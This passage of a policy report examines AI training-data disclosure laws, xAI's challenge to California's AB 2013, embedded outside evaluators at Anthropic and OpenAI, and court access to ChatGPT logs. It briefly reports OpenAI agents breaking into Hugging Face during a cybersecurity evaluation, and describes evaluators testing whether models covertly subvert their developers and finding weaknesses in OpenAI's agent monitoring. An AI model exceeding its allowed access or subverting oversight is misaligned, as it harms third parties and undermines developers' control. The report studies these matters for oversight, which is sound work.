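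California's list is in some respects more demanding than the EU's, since it asks for owners and dates of first use. But it provides no form and sets no threshold, so a developer might answer the first item with "the public internet" or with 200,000 names. Shen and colleagues attribute some of this vagueness to lobbying, which led legislators to replace "a description" with "a high-level summary". AB 2013 also lacks SB 53's redaction clause, so developers must write vaguely or go to court to protect a trade secret.

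### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025 on three constitutional grounds. It argues that the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets are trade secrets, so forced publication takes its property without compensation. It also argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that terms such as "dataset" and "high-level" are too vague for a developer to know what it must publish. xAI adds that consumers care about how well a model performs, so only competitors would benefit from the details.

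On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the state can regulate if it has a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He found it hard to believe that the information was useless to every consumer, since someone might reasonably want to know whether a model had trained on medical data. He thought the twelve items made the law clear enough for now. According to PPC Land, the property claim failed at this stage because xAI had described its secrets too abstractly. The ruling was provisional, and Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could still win on free speech.

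The appeal is largely about how strictly judges should examine such laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, while California wants a lenient test for factual statements about products. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed standard because a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems. If xAI won broadly on free speech grounds, the safety-report laws in California, New York and Illinois could also be at risk. A win on property or vagueness grounds would probably do less damage to other laws.

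The appeals court heard the case on November 18, and Popular AI reports no decision by November 28. The law remains in force. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, a reasonable question because the law describes its list as incomplete. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that, in a separate case that month, the same court let California require companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and financial risk. The court may be willing to divide AB 2013 in a similar way.

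xAI's property claim looks strongest for its oldest models. It released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before the governor signed the law in September 2024, and Grok-3 and Grok-4 afterwards. The *Monsanto* ruling would count against it on the later models. Even on the earlier ones, xAI doesn't appear to have had a promise of secrecy like Monsanto's.

*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from the campaign group CAIDP, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from other people. A novel selection of public material can be a trade secret, so the objection doesn't defeat xAI's claim in law. But it strengthens the case for telling those people whether their own material is included, which reveals far less than disclosing the whole list.

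### What the published summaries tell a reader

xAI has already posted a summary, which it describes as limited and free of trade secrets. If that is all California requires, xAI loses very little by complying. The other published summaries suggest that companies have read the law in much the same way:

| Summary | What a reader can learn | What a reader can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It uses public data, partners' data, users' and trainers' data, and synthetic data, and began collecting around 2018 | Which sources went into which model |
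| Google | Its datasets may include copyrighted material, and some include consumer or personal information | Which of its many products this applies to |
| Anthropic | How it acquires and processes data, with an attempt at every required item | Whether a particular work or person is in the data |
| xAI | It uses public internet data and third-party material, among other broad groups | Which sites or suppliers |

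Google's disclosure is broad but explains little. A single statement covers everything from advertising to YouTube to Gemini, and says that some datasets include "aggregate consumer information and/or personal information". The law requires a separate answer for each type of information, but "and/or" leaves unclear which of the two the datasets contain.

Such a summary may give an illustrator a type of source and a period to investigate. In MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), supporters of the law warn that undisclosed training data can contain personal information, illegal material and leaked test questions. They are right, but none of these four summaries would reveal a specific instance of these problems.

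### Three fallacies, tested

Shen and colleagues argue that laws on data disclosure often fail because the required details don't match the laws' purpose, nobody can enforce accuracy, and even accurate disclosures may not change what companies do. They support the last two points with the history of American food labels. In 1994, regulators found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

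Shen and colleagues' best-supported point is that the level of detail doesn't match the purpose of disclosure. No current law requires a developer to tell a person whether her data is in the training set, and the local-history example shows that the EU's domain list doesn't reveal this for most sites. But the owners of 20,000 domains in that example do get a definite answer from the list, a benefit Shen and colleagues hardly consider. The European Commission also makes a more modest promise in its *General FAQ*, that rightsholders will be better able to assess what kinds of content a developer used and whether it followed the rules on data mining. The template can probably make that possible. Buyers also get a usable answer when a developer has to say whether it trained on customers' conversations.

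The criticism about enforcement fits California much better than the EU. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty. It would probably be enforced through the state's unfair competition law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits using copyrighted books may face a far more expensive lawsuit, so it has good reason to stay vague. California's Justice Department has at least requested money to monitor compliance. The EU has a named regulator and large fines, but the regulator has ruled out checking individual works, and an outsider with access only to the model usually can't check the summary either.

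The claim about impact still rests mostly on an analogy with food labelling. Shen and colleagues point out that new rules on labelling sesame led to more foods listing it, and a developer could likewise declare every kind of data instead of using less. But after the US required labels to show trans fat from 2006, many manufacturers changed their recipes. They could replace the fat, whereas a buyer who objects to scraped data may find that every capable model uses it. The AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect.

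On this evidence, these summaries can inform buyers and give rightsholders leads, but they can't tell most individuals whether a developer used their work.

### Lookup services and inspection

A private lookup service would answer that question without publishing the list. The Commission already recommends a voluntary version for domains that a summary leaves out. It might work like this:

1. The owner proves that she controls the site by placing a code on it.
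2. The developer searches the data it actually used, after filtering.
3. She learns whether her pages are there, how many, and when the developer collected them.

A rival could look up only its own sites, so the developer's mix of training data would stay fairly well protected. But an attacker could find out whether the developer had taken text he planted on his own site. That is a reason to answer requests only after the model's release and to limit repeated ones.

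Authors would need to search training data by text, because searching by web address would miss a pirated copy of a novel on somebody else's site. Shen and colleagues warn that exact matching misses paraphrases and translations. A model's answers can't establish whether it trained on a text, because models have completed passages word for word without having trained on them. For personal data, searching for a particular post is safer than searching for a name, because many people may share the name and a stalker could enter it.

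The developer could also lie, and publishing a hash of its source list before training would expose only later deletions from that list. An authority could test the service by comparing a random sample of its answers with the raw data. If 2% of the answers were wrong, checking 150 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This would take far less work than examining every copyright claim, and the authority could keep the data confidential.

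A court can order an inspection when money or a legal right is at stake. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors obtained permission to inspect OpenAI's training data. xAI cites an order in the same case as evidence that courts protect such data as secret. Both can be true because a court can let one side's experts examine a dataset but forbid them to reveal it. But an author usually has to sue before she can ask for an inspection, and she could use a lookup service to find out whether suing is worthwhile.

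## Giving outside evaluators access to models and internal records

The plaintiffs in *Tremblay* needed a court's permission for their experts to inspect OpenAI's training data. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting some outside evaluators by agreement. In an embedded evaluation, the evaluator's staff work on the developer's premises or in its systems, read records that the public doesn't see, and publish what the agreement allows.

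Access for outside evaluators can fill a gap that the cryptographic methods leave. An evaluator who can read the computing records and question the people who ran the toxin test has a fair chance of finding any runs that the developer didn't report.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives further reasons. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, points out that outsiders have usually tested a model's final checkpoint, the saved version that the developer is about to release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for months. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, and nobody can test those by sending questions to a finished model. Apollo's main example is the incident in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke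 into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. That behaviour arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint. The argument is sound, although Apollo was preparing to do the work it recommends.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Anthropic pledged to give evaluators the access of an employee, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on September 12. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to six people from METR, whom it likened to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16.

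### The terms to settle first

An agreement should begin with the question that the evaluator is trying to answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. At OpenAI, Apollo is to test four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to work against its developer's intentions:

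1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Somebody could detect the reasoning behind it.

A written claim shows how much access the evaluator needs. The third claim covers every model and every session, so a single bad session disproves it, but a clean look at one model does little to support it. It also matters who picks the records. If an evaluator draws 3,000 transcripts at random and would recognise subversion on sight, finding none gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%. That could still mean a thousand cases in a million sessions. If the developer picked the transcripts, the evaluator can't conclude even that much. (Where transcripts include customers' conversations, the agreement also needs privacy terms.)

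Evaluators seldom know at the start which records they will need. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, can ask for more access as its work at OpenAI proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Such reporting is weaker than a right to the records, but it makes refusals visible.

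OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Those are fair reasons to keep someone away from unreleased models. But a developer could misuse the same power to turn away a well-known critic. It should therefore have to give a written reason for each rejection, and the evaluator should be free to publish how many people were rejected. OpenAI also supplies the devices and the workspace. Using the company's machines makes theft harder, but it may let the company see which files the evaluators open. The evaluators need somewhere private to discuss what they find.

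Payment is the most obvious threat to independence and the easiest to remove. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though it used free tokens, mostly to analyse data. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably do without any one company's free tokens, but it still depends on companies for access. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access in future, and a ban on fees wouldn't remove this pressure. A fixed term of access that the developer can't cut short would help a little, and a legal duty to admit evaluators would help more.

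Individuals can also have conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cool-off periods, which normally delay a move from one organisation to the other.

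The independence of Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is harder to judge. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests some independence, but OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's work, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

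Interviews need their own rule because employees know things that nobody wrote down, such as why a team dropped a test. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against an employee's mistake or a misheard remark, but it also lets OpenAI hold back a true statement by declining to confirm it. Apollo can tell readers when that happens and how it limits the conclusions. The agreement should set a deadline for OpenAI's answer, since an unanswered request may not count as a refusal.

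The grounds for redaction should be narrower than "non-public information", the ground used in METR's autumn assessment, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Apollo's terms are better. They let OpenAI request the redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. However, motives are hard to prove, and an embarrassing passage will often contain confidential information too. A better clause would require the developer to state what harm publishing the passage could lead to and which readers could cause it.

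OpenAI also wants time to fix findings before they are published, which is one of its seven principles for assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Delay is justified when the finding is a hole in a monitoring system, which an attacker could use until OpenAI closes it. If the finding is that a test was badly designed, delay would mainly protect the company's reputation. The agreement should tie any delay to a particular flaw and set a final date. METR published its Anthropic assessment a week after its staff finished their work there, so checking a long report for secrets doesn't have to take months.

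If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the dispute with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, a board-level body that Transluce can also approach directly. The committee is separate from management but still belongs to the organisation under assessment. An outside arbitrator would be better. The arbitrator could read the disputed passage in confidence, much as a European court can examine an alleged trade secret before deciding who may see it.

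The last term of an access agreement is the evaluator's right to describe the other terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot. Granting this right doesn't require the developer to reveal trade secrets, and a developer that refuses is asking the evaluator to let readers assume the evaluator worked under better conditions than it did.

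### Five arrangements compared

The agreements differ, even though all are described as "embedded." The first row covers METR's completed assessment at Anthropic, and the others cover plans that OpenAI and its evaluators announced in November.

| Evaluator | Time and people | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Eleven weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Internal data and about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models | METR controlled its conclusions; Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could say so |
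| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Whether models subvert their developer, and whether anyone could tell | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff; the two sides dispute the scope | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions; staff statements need attestation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, the second only provisionally agreed | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR publishes independently; OpenAI may redact confidential material and request a delay |
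| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, on site | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Results on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions; the full version goes to a board committee |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training | The models' internal workings, studied with Goodfire's own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

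(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and alignment tests look for behaviour such as deception.)

OpenAI has limited METR's first assessment to one training run, but within that run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and chooses its own searches and experiments. The other arrangements could give evaluators the same control, because a narrow assessment that the evaluator directs can produce a firmer conclusion than a broad one in which the developer picks what to show.

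Transluce plans to record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering access, independence and transparency. Without a common list, evaluators may report only the conditions that reflect well on them. The list also lets readers compare two reports and see, for example, that one evaluator chose its own samples and the other didn't. But Transluce's promise to document its conditions doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will meet every one in the standard. Even a report that follows AEF-1 carefully may show that the evaluator had too little access to answer its question.

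### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest test of embedded evaluation so far is METR's assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR also reviewed part of the company's August risk report. Anthropic announced employee-like access after most of the assessment period had passed, so the assessment is only a partial guide to how the newer terms will work.

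METR saw Anthropic's benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it was in effect auditing Anthropic's measurements and talking to the people who had made them.

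Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR got noticeably different answers from different ways of analysing it:

| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
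|---|---|
| METR's main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers possible error in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

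In the assessment, METR also tried to establish what caused the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. On that estimate, if the pace had exactly doubled, other factors alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate. METR described this attribution as substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on it.

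The interviews helped here because researchers emphasized different factors. One said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another named hiring as probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the computers to run it, so a large gain in personal speed can produce a much smaller gain in the company's progress.

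METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's report includes a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items were key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says the report describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions, either in this table or elsewhere.

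Anthropic also restricted the review in a way that redactions wouldn't reveal. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The timing suggests that Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding, but the public has good reason to ask how it divides its computing power. If METR hadn't disclosed the change, readers might have assumed that it had looked and found nothing wrong.

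### How far to discount a conclusion

METR said that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". How much more depends on the conclusion.

The redactions probably deprived readers of less information about the size of the acceleration than one would expect. Somebody with only the published benchmark analysis would put the figure between about 1.1 and 2.9. METR had seen much more and still wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The hidden evidence may have shifted METR's best guess, but it can't have settled the matter, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which is mild evidence that the redactions didn't conceal a dispute between the company and its evaluator.

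The attribution to AI deserves less confidence. Challenging the 80% figure would require the estimates of algorithmic progress, which Anthropic removed. The outlook has the same problem. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the details about bottlenecks were also withheld. Both claims are useful as the opinions of a well-placed observer, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind them.

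Cotra's case for publishing evidence as well as verdicts is strongest here. If other scientists see only the verdict, they have to rely on the evaluator's reputation, and a company that chooses its own evaluators can choose them for their reputations. METR helped readers somewhat by reporting that its team wasn't unanimous and listing reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. An evaluator that favored the company would have had little reason to do either. These disclosures suggest that METR was honest, but it could still have misread the data.

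OpenAI will let Transluce test at least one model that exists only inside the company, but their agreement forbids Transluce to publish results related to internal-only models. The ban applies whether a model deceives its testers or behaves perfectly. Readers therefore can't learn anything about internal models from Transluce's public report, and they have no reason to take the omission as a sign of bad results.

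OpenAI understandably wants to keep an unannounced product secret. But a permanent bar removes the results that embedding was supposed to provide, since the dangers of internal use were a main reason for bringing evaluators inside. A bar that expired when OpenAI released the model, or after a year if it had not done so by then, would protect most of the commercial interest.

The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, so OpenAI's managers can't hide a bad result from the board, and the committee can press them to act on it. The public benefits only if the committee presses them. Transluce could ask for permission to say publicly whether its private report raised a serious concern. Such a statement would reveal nothing about the model's abilities and would make it harder for the committee to ignore the concern.

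The most important term for readers is the evaluator's right to disclose refusals and redactions and to say which conclusions depend on them. Payment and vetting affect how far to trust an evaluator in general, but readers can use these disclosures to decide which findings to doubt. Suppose an evaluator inside the developer's offices reviews the toxin test and reports that it read the scores of all sixty volunteers, but that the developer withheld the transcripts of the twelve who used the model and failed. Readers can accept the finding that the model helped untrained people, which doesn't depend on those transcripts, and reserve judgment on any explanation of why some volunteers failed, which does. If the evaluator could say only that "access was limited", readers wouldn't know which of the two to doubt.

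### The dispute over Apollo's access

OpenAI's programme drew criticism as soon as it began. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported on November 18 that many safety researchers thought it fell far short of what the company had promised. Transluce itself had said that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

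In early December the argument moved from the pilot's terms to how OpenAI was applying them. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

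In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, who replied that Meinke's statement was a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving ...". Chen also said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while discussions continued. Nightingale, a non-profit safety group, sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced and too little to assess the claims in Apollo's scope.

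Chen's word "initial" is relevant because OpenAI had announced the access for the first of two stages, and Apollo's first report is to deal only with training. A narrow start would therefore not by itself break the agreement. If OpenAI soon widens the access, the complaint will look premature.

The wording of the announcement favours Apollo, however. OpenAI promised access in that first stage to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", all in the plural. In the same announcement, it said METR's first assessment would focus on a single training run, so it evidently could have described Apollo's that way if it had intended to. The word "selected" gives OpenAI plenty of discretion, but hardly enough to limit access to part of one model.

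The narrower scope also can't support the claims that Apollo was to test. Apollo could refute the first claim by finding that the part of one model's training that it examined rewarded subversion. If it found nothing, it would have learned little about OpenAI's other models and nothing about their behaviour during internal use. It could then report only that it found no incentive for subversion in the part it examined, and OpenAI could not fairly cite that as evidence that its models are safe.

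The two sides could have avoided much of this by listing in the agreement the models, training runs and types of record for each stage, and the date access would begin. The dates matter because access that arrives in the last two weeks of a four-month assessment is nearly useless. The evaluator should also have the right to describe publicly the conditions it works under from the day it signs. Apollo complained less than three weeks after the announcement, when OpenAI could still change course. If Apollo had been required to wait for its final report, readers would have learned of the problem after the assessment was over.

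The access outside assessors get matters to OpenAI beyond the pilot, because its argument against publicly led oversight depends on it. Faisal notes that the company has resisted such oversight on the ground that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate leading models, and has offered outside assessors as the alternative.

### The evaluator as a target

Sharing a developer's secrets with an outside evaluator gives attackers another place to steal them. METR disclosed in August 2026 that it had suffered two notable security incidents earlier in the year. In the first, attackers stole an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. In the second, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. The stolen key worked only for public models, which supports that view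 of the first incident.

Neither attack seems to have done much harm, but both show that somebody thought METR was worth attacking. METR is also becoming a more valuable target. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and some of its work involves looking for weaknesses in their defences. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. METR has carried out similar tests at Anthropic. If it kept detailed notes from both companies on its own computers, a single break-in could expose the weaknesses of two competitors.

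Developers therefore have a security reason to limit what evaluators can take away, and to ask for separate teams when one organisation works for several rivals. That reason is weaker for limiting what evaluators can see on the developer's premises, because the secrets are already there. Those premises aren't perfectly safe either. EconoTimes relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems are highly vulnerable to hackers working for foreign states.

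An evaluator that asks companies to submit to outside checks should accept one itself. METR's account of its incidents currently rests on its own investigation. It could have a security firm test its systems each year and publish a summary, leaving out the details of how any flaw works until METR has fixed it.

Keeping all the evidence on the developer's machines greatly reduces the risk of theft, but it leaves the developer in control of records that may support criticism of it. If the developer later disputes the report, the evaluator may no longer be able to open the files it relied on. On its last day of access, the evaluator could publish a hash of those files and its own notes, which would let it prove later that nobody had altered them. A hash can't prevent deletion, so the agreement should require the developer to keep the originals for a fixed period, as California already does for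 unredacted safety documents. It should also name who may open them in a dispute.

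## Letting auditors, researchers and courts see user conversations

User logs, the stored records of what people typed to an AI system and what it answered, can show things that tests can't, such as whether a repaired filter held up against real users, what a chatbot told someone in crisis, or whether it copied a newspaper article. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and their complaint drew heavily on conversations they had found on his phone. Usually, though, only the company has a record of the conversations.

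The logs also contain things people would tell almost nobody else. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) mentioned intimate letters, questions about immigration status and personal finances among the everyday uses of ChatGPT. The people who wrote those messages didn't agree to take part in an audit or a lawsuit, and most will never learn that somebody read them.

### Why removing names may not protect people

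In 2006, AOL released search data from 650,000 users with their names removed, but two New York Times reporters identified one user from her searches. OpenAI cited this example when the Times asked for OpenAI's logs.

Conversations can reveal more than searches because people explain themselves. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT logs often run to more than 5,000 words and may include addresses or passwords. Software can find most of these, but it has more trouble spotting ordinary details that identify someone in combination. For example, a midwife might mention her twins, her recent move from Lisbon and the small town where she now works. Together, these facts may fit only one person, even if she never gives her name. AI also makes it easier to guess personal details. Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer traits such as location and income from people's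 Reddit posts, with up to 85% accuracy on the first guess.

A person is much easier to recognize when all their chats are linked, so a company should normally remove the links before showing the chats to anyone. Without the links, however, a reader can no longer spot a user who splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts over several days.

### A procedure for opening logs

Suppose the developer in the toxin test has repaired its filter, and an auditor wants to know whether real users still get past it.

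1. State the question. "How often has the model given usable help with this step since the repair?" is narrow enough to answer. "Is anyone misusing the model?" could justify reading everything.
2. Ask whether totals would answer it. The developer can count the requests its filter blocked without anyone reading a chat. That count says nothing about requests the filter missed, so here the auditor needs some conversations.
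3. Choose the smallest adequate sample. The auditor should draw it at random from a complete list of chats.
4. De-identify the sample. Both sides should check a small batch first, because software that removes too little exposes people and software that removes too much ruins the evidence.
5. Restrict the viewing environment. The auditor reads on a machine that blocks copying and records who opened what.
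6. Control what leaves. Counts and paraphrases are usually enough, and a second person should check that no paraphrase gives somebody away.
7. Delete the sample and all working copies on a date fixed in advance, but keep the method and the counts. If a court may need the chats again, one custodian should hold them until the case ends.

The restricted environment can itself cause disputes. When the Times and other publishers inspected OpenAI's training data in a locked-down "sandbox", they complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results. OpenAI replies in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times had requested the change that caused the problem, and that the Times only had to run its searches again. If a neutral party had hosted the data, the court would not have had to deal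 with this dispute.

### How many chats to read

If a fraction p of all chats are harmful, the probability that n random chats include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. An auditor who reads 30,000 random chats and finds no harmful ones can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

This assumes that the auditor recognises every case. If she, or the software helping her, catches only 60% of them, the bound becomes 3/(0.6n) and she needs a larger sample:

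| Rate to rule out | Chats needed if every case is recognised | Chats needed if 60% are recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 5 million |

The bound also fails if the sample isn't random. Suppose the developer leaves out chats that users have deleted, and these make up a tenth of the total. Finding no harmful chats in 30,000 of the rest gives no information about the deleted ones. All of the deleted chats could be harmful, so the guaranteed limit on the overall rate rises from 0.01% to about 10%. The true rate is unlikely to be that high, but the auditor would need other evidence to show this. Heavy users cause a milder problem, because the auditor learns much less about users in general from 30,000 chats by 500 people than from the same number by 30,000 people.

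A deliberately biased search is useful for finding failures. An auditor who looks only at chats the filter nearly blocked will probably find them sooner, and the developer can then fix them. But the auditor can't use her count to estimate the failure rate across all users.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The largest dispute over user logs so far began with a copyright claim. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and several other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers alleged that OpenAI had trained its models on their articles and that ChatGPT sometimes repeated passages to users word for word. Logs could show how often that happened, but OpenAI was routinely deleting some of them.

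On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...". According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, the order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that people had a legal right to have erased. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein refused to lift it in June. He noted that the user agreement already allowed the company to keep data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

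By October, the two sides had agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep preserving chats, and the court approved the agreement. OpenAI could resume deleting new chats but had to keep those it had already set aside.

The publishers had a legitimate concern, because they could not search deleted chats. But the order suspended deletion for a vast number of people so that lawyers could later examine a small sample. Keeping a random 1% of the chats due for deletion would have shown whether they differed from chats that users had kept, and would have let OpenAI keep its promise to delete the other 99%.

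### The demand for 20 million conversations

The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, which its expert considered statistically valid. The company estimated that preparing them would take about 12 weeks, compared with 36 weeks for 120 million. The publishers accepted and, in August 2025, chose the conversations from a list of metadata, such as the date of each chat.

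The two sides had apparently never agreed on how much of the sample OpenAI would hand over. OpenAI expected to search it and hand over the chats that concerned the publishers' articles, but in October the publishers demanded the whole sample.

OpenAI argued that the demand was disproportionate because, by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million chats, or 200 to 1,200, were likely to be relevant. It relied on a 2010 appeals ruling, *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, which overturned an order to hand over thousands of wiretapped calls without first removing the irrelevant ones. It also cited a case about a weight-loss app in which the judge had ordered the parties to use search terms. OpenAI regarded de-identification and a protective order (which limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it) as only the minimum protection for relevant chats.

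In a letter to the judge, the news publishers called OpenAI's privacy argument "simply a pretext" (News Plaintiffs, 2025). They argued that OpenAI was already removing identifying details from the whole sample, and that negotiating search terms would reveal their own lawyers' strategy. They also cited a music publishers' case in which Anthropic had to produce five million prompts and answers. OpenAI (2025) replied that Anthropic had volunteered the full set, so the judge in that case never had to decide whether irrelevant chats should be left out.

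Both sides had reason to be careful about precedent. The Times had claimed reporters' privilege over logs of its own staff using OpenAI's models.

### How the judges weighed relevance and privacy

Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025. According to Law360, she found that the company had not shown why existing court orders and its "exhaustive de-identification" failed to protect users. In December she declined to reconsider and held that chats without any copied articles could still be relevant to fair use, the legal doctrine OpenAI relies on to justify the copying.

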